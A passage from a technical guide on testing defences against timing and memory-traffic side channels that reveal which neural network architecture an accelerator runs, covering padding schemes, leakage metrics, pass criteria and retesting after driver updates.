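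| End of the inference | Different durations | Highest possible success rate | Information leaked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 6 | 100% | 2.58 bits | 0.33 s |
| Slots of 0.25 s | 3 | 50% | 1.46 bits | 0.46 s |
| Slots of 0.35 s | 2 | 33% | 0.92 bits | 0.47 s |
| Always 0.70 s | 1 | 17% | 0 bits | 0.70 s |

Slots of 0.35 seconds leak less than slots of 0.25 seconds, and the networks take almost the same time on average. With 0.25-second slots, AlexNet is the only network that takes 0.50 seconds, so the observer always recognises it. With 0.35-second slots, AlexNet takes the same time as each of the three ResNets.

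A real shaper may also leak through small irregularities in its timing, so the owner still has to test the actual trace. Countermeasures can fall far short of an ideal shaper. Cai and colleagues found that an ideal attacker had a 41.5% success rate among 800 pages against the fixed-interval scheme proposed by Dyer and colleagues. The scheme designed by Cai and colleagues reduced that rate to 3.4% with the same amount of extra traffic.

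### How the measures can mislead

Recall alone is almost useless when boundaries are rare, because a detector that reports every reading as a boundary finds them all. The owner should record precision at several levels of recall. A detector that finds nine of VGG-16's 11 boundaries with few false reports could be more dangerous than one that reports 100,000 candidates to find all 11, but only the second would succeed in a test that requires complete detection.

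Accuracy at identifying an item from a closed list depends on the number of candidates. In the web experiment by Dyer and colleagues, a classifier that used only total time was 82% accurate with two pages, 9% with 128 and 3% with 775. Those results are 1.6, 12 and 23 times as good as guessing, so the classifier's advantage over chance grew even as its accuracy fell.

A closed list can also make an attack look too strong, because the victim may be running something that isn't on the list. Suppose an attack recognises a particular model in 95% of its runs and wrongly reports it in 5% of other runs. If one run in a hundred uses that model, about 16% of the reports will be correct. Cai and colleagues calculate such open-world results from closed-world experiments. The closed list is still the right test when the attacker already knows that the owner uses one of a few public models.

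Mutual information is an average, so it can hide the countermeasure's complete failure to protect one model. For example, the observer always recognises AlexNet, but a reader could not tell this from the 1.46 bits in the table.

Estimates of mutual information are also rarely zero, so they need a baseline. Shrivastava and Sarangi used random data. For write-to-read distance, their estimates were 0.324 for the random data, 0.456 for their own *NeuroPlug* and 0.635 for *DNNCloak*. A model's owner could get a similar baseline by shuffling the model labels on their own traces.

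Different measures can rank the same defences differently. Shrivastava and Sarangi also calculated Fisher information, which indicates how precisely an attacker could estimate a secret value. For memory traffic, *DNNCloak* scored 0.038, lower than *NeuroPlug* at 0.057 and even random data at 0.123. *DNNCloak* looks safest by this measure, but its mutual information was almost twice *NeuroPlug*'s.

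*NeuroPlug* also reports that its countermeasure passed the runs test, which checks whether a sequence looks random. This is weak evidence about leakage, because a sequence can look random and still be longer for a larger model.

To measure the remaining search space, Shrivastava and Sarangi assume that an attacker ranks the possible sizes of each layer from most to least likely. They then multiply together the true size's position in each layer's ranking. If the true size is in 1,000th place for each of five layers, the attacker faces 10<sup>15</sup> combinations.

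A network with 50 layers and only two remaining options for each has about 10<sup>15</sup> possible combinations, but the attacker has nearly worked out every layer and would get about half of them right by guessing. The owner should therefore check the number of options per layer as well as the total. The count also depends on what the attacker knows about similar networks, so the owner should assume the attacker has all the public information about them.

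As a final check, the owner can train the attacker's best candidate architectures. Shrivastava and Sarangi did this with the nine best guesses against *NeuroPlug*. The trained guesses reached 10% to 20% accuracy on a ten-class task, about the same as randomly generated models, so the guesses were poor. To judge whether a recovered architecture is useful, the owner should compare it with a public network.

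### What should count as a pass

The countermeasure should keep the best retrained attack from identifying models any better than a guess based only on how common each model is. The owner should give the attack the total time and as many runs as the observer could collect, and check the result for each model separately. If the owner has chosen to use time slots, the attack may reveal the slot but should do no better than guessing among the models in it.

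No experiment can prove that the leak is exactly zero, so the owner should set a limit on the leak in advance and collect enough runs to check whether it is below that limit. With six equally common models, random guessing is right 16.7% of the time. If an attack is right in 17.0% of 6,000 independent test runs, the owner can be fairly confident that its true success rate is below about 18%.

Reconstruction requires a different test, because the architecture may not be on any list. A defence should pass only if it meets three conditions:

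- The boundary detector does no better on the protected trace than on an artificial constant trace.
- With the true boundaries supplied, the layer classifier does no better than one that uses only layer durations.
- The attack cannot distinguish two models that differ in just one secret property, such as 64 or 128 filters in one layer.

The third condition adapts a method that Cai and colleagues used for web traffic. They recorded the same page 400 times and changed one feature in a copy of each recording. They then trained a classifier on half of the recordings to tell the originals from the copies, and tested it on the other half. For two models with 200 test traces each, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be clear evidence of a leak, but 52% would not rule one out.

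If a defence narrowly fails one of these conditions, a large search space may still make reconstruction impractical. An address trace leaves 24 candidate architectures for AlexNet, which is few enough to train them all, so a defence that leaves a similar number has clearly failed.

The published shaping test is incomplete by these standards. The layer classifiers meet the second condition, but the test had no constant-trace baseline and did not include similar pairs. Constant-rate shaping does not prevent identification unless the owner also pads the end time.

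### Testing again after a change

A new compiler version can choose different tiles, and a new model may contain layers that the test never covered. A driver update could turn the protection off. In *SESAME*, the driver writes the shaper's rate and its on-off setting to registers on the chip. In the prototype, the researchers calculated the rate by hand and passed it to the driver on the command line, a step where mistakes would be easy in a real deployment.

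After a driver update, a short test may be enough. The owner can record a few traces with the shaper off to check that the measurement still works, then turn the shaper on and check that the rate and total time match the earlier results. A new architecture or a change of tiles requires the full test, including retraining. If only the weights have changed, the owner needs to test again only if the chip compresses data or skips zeros.
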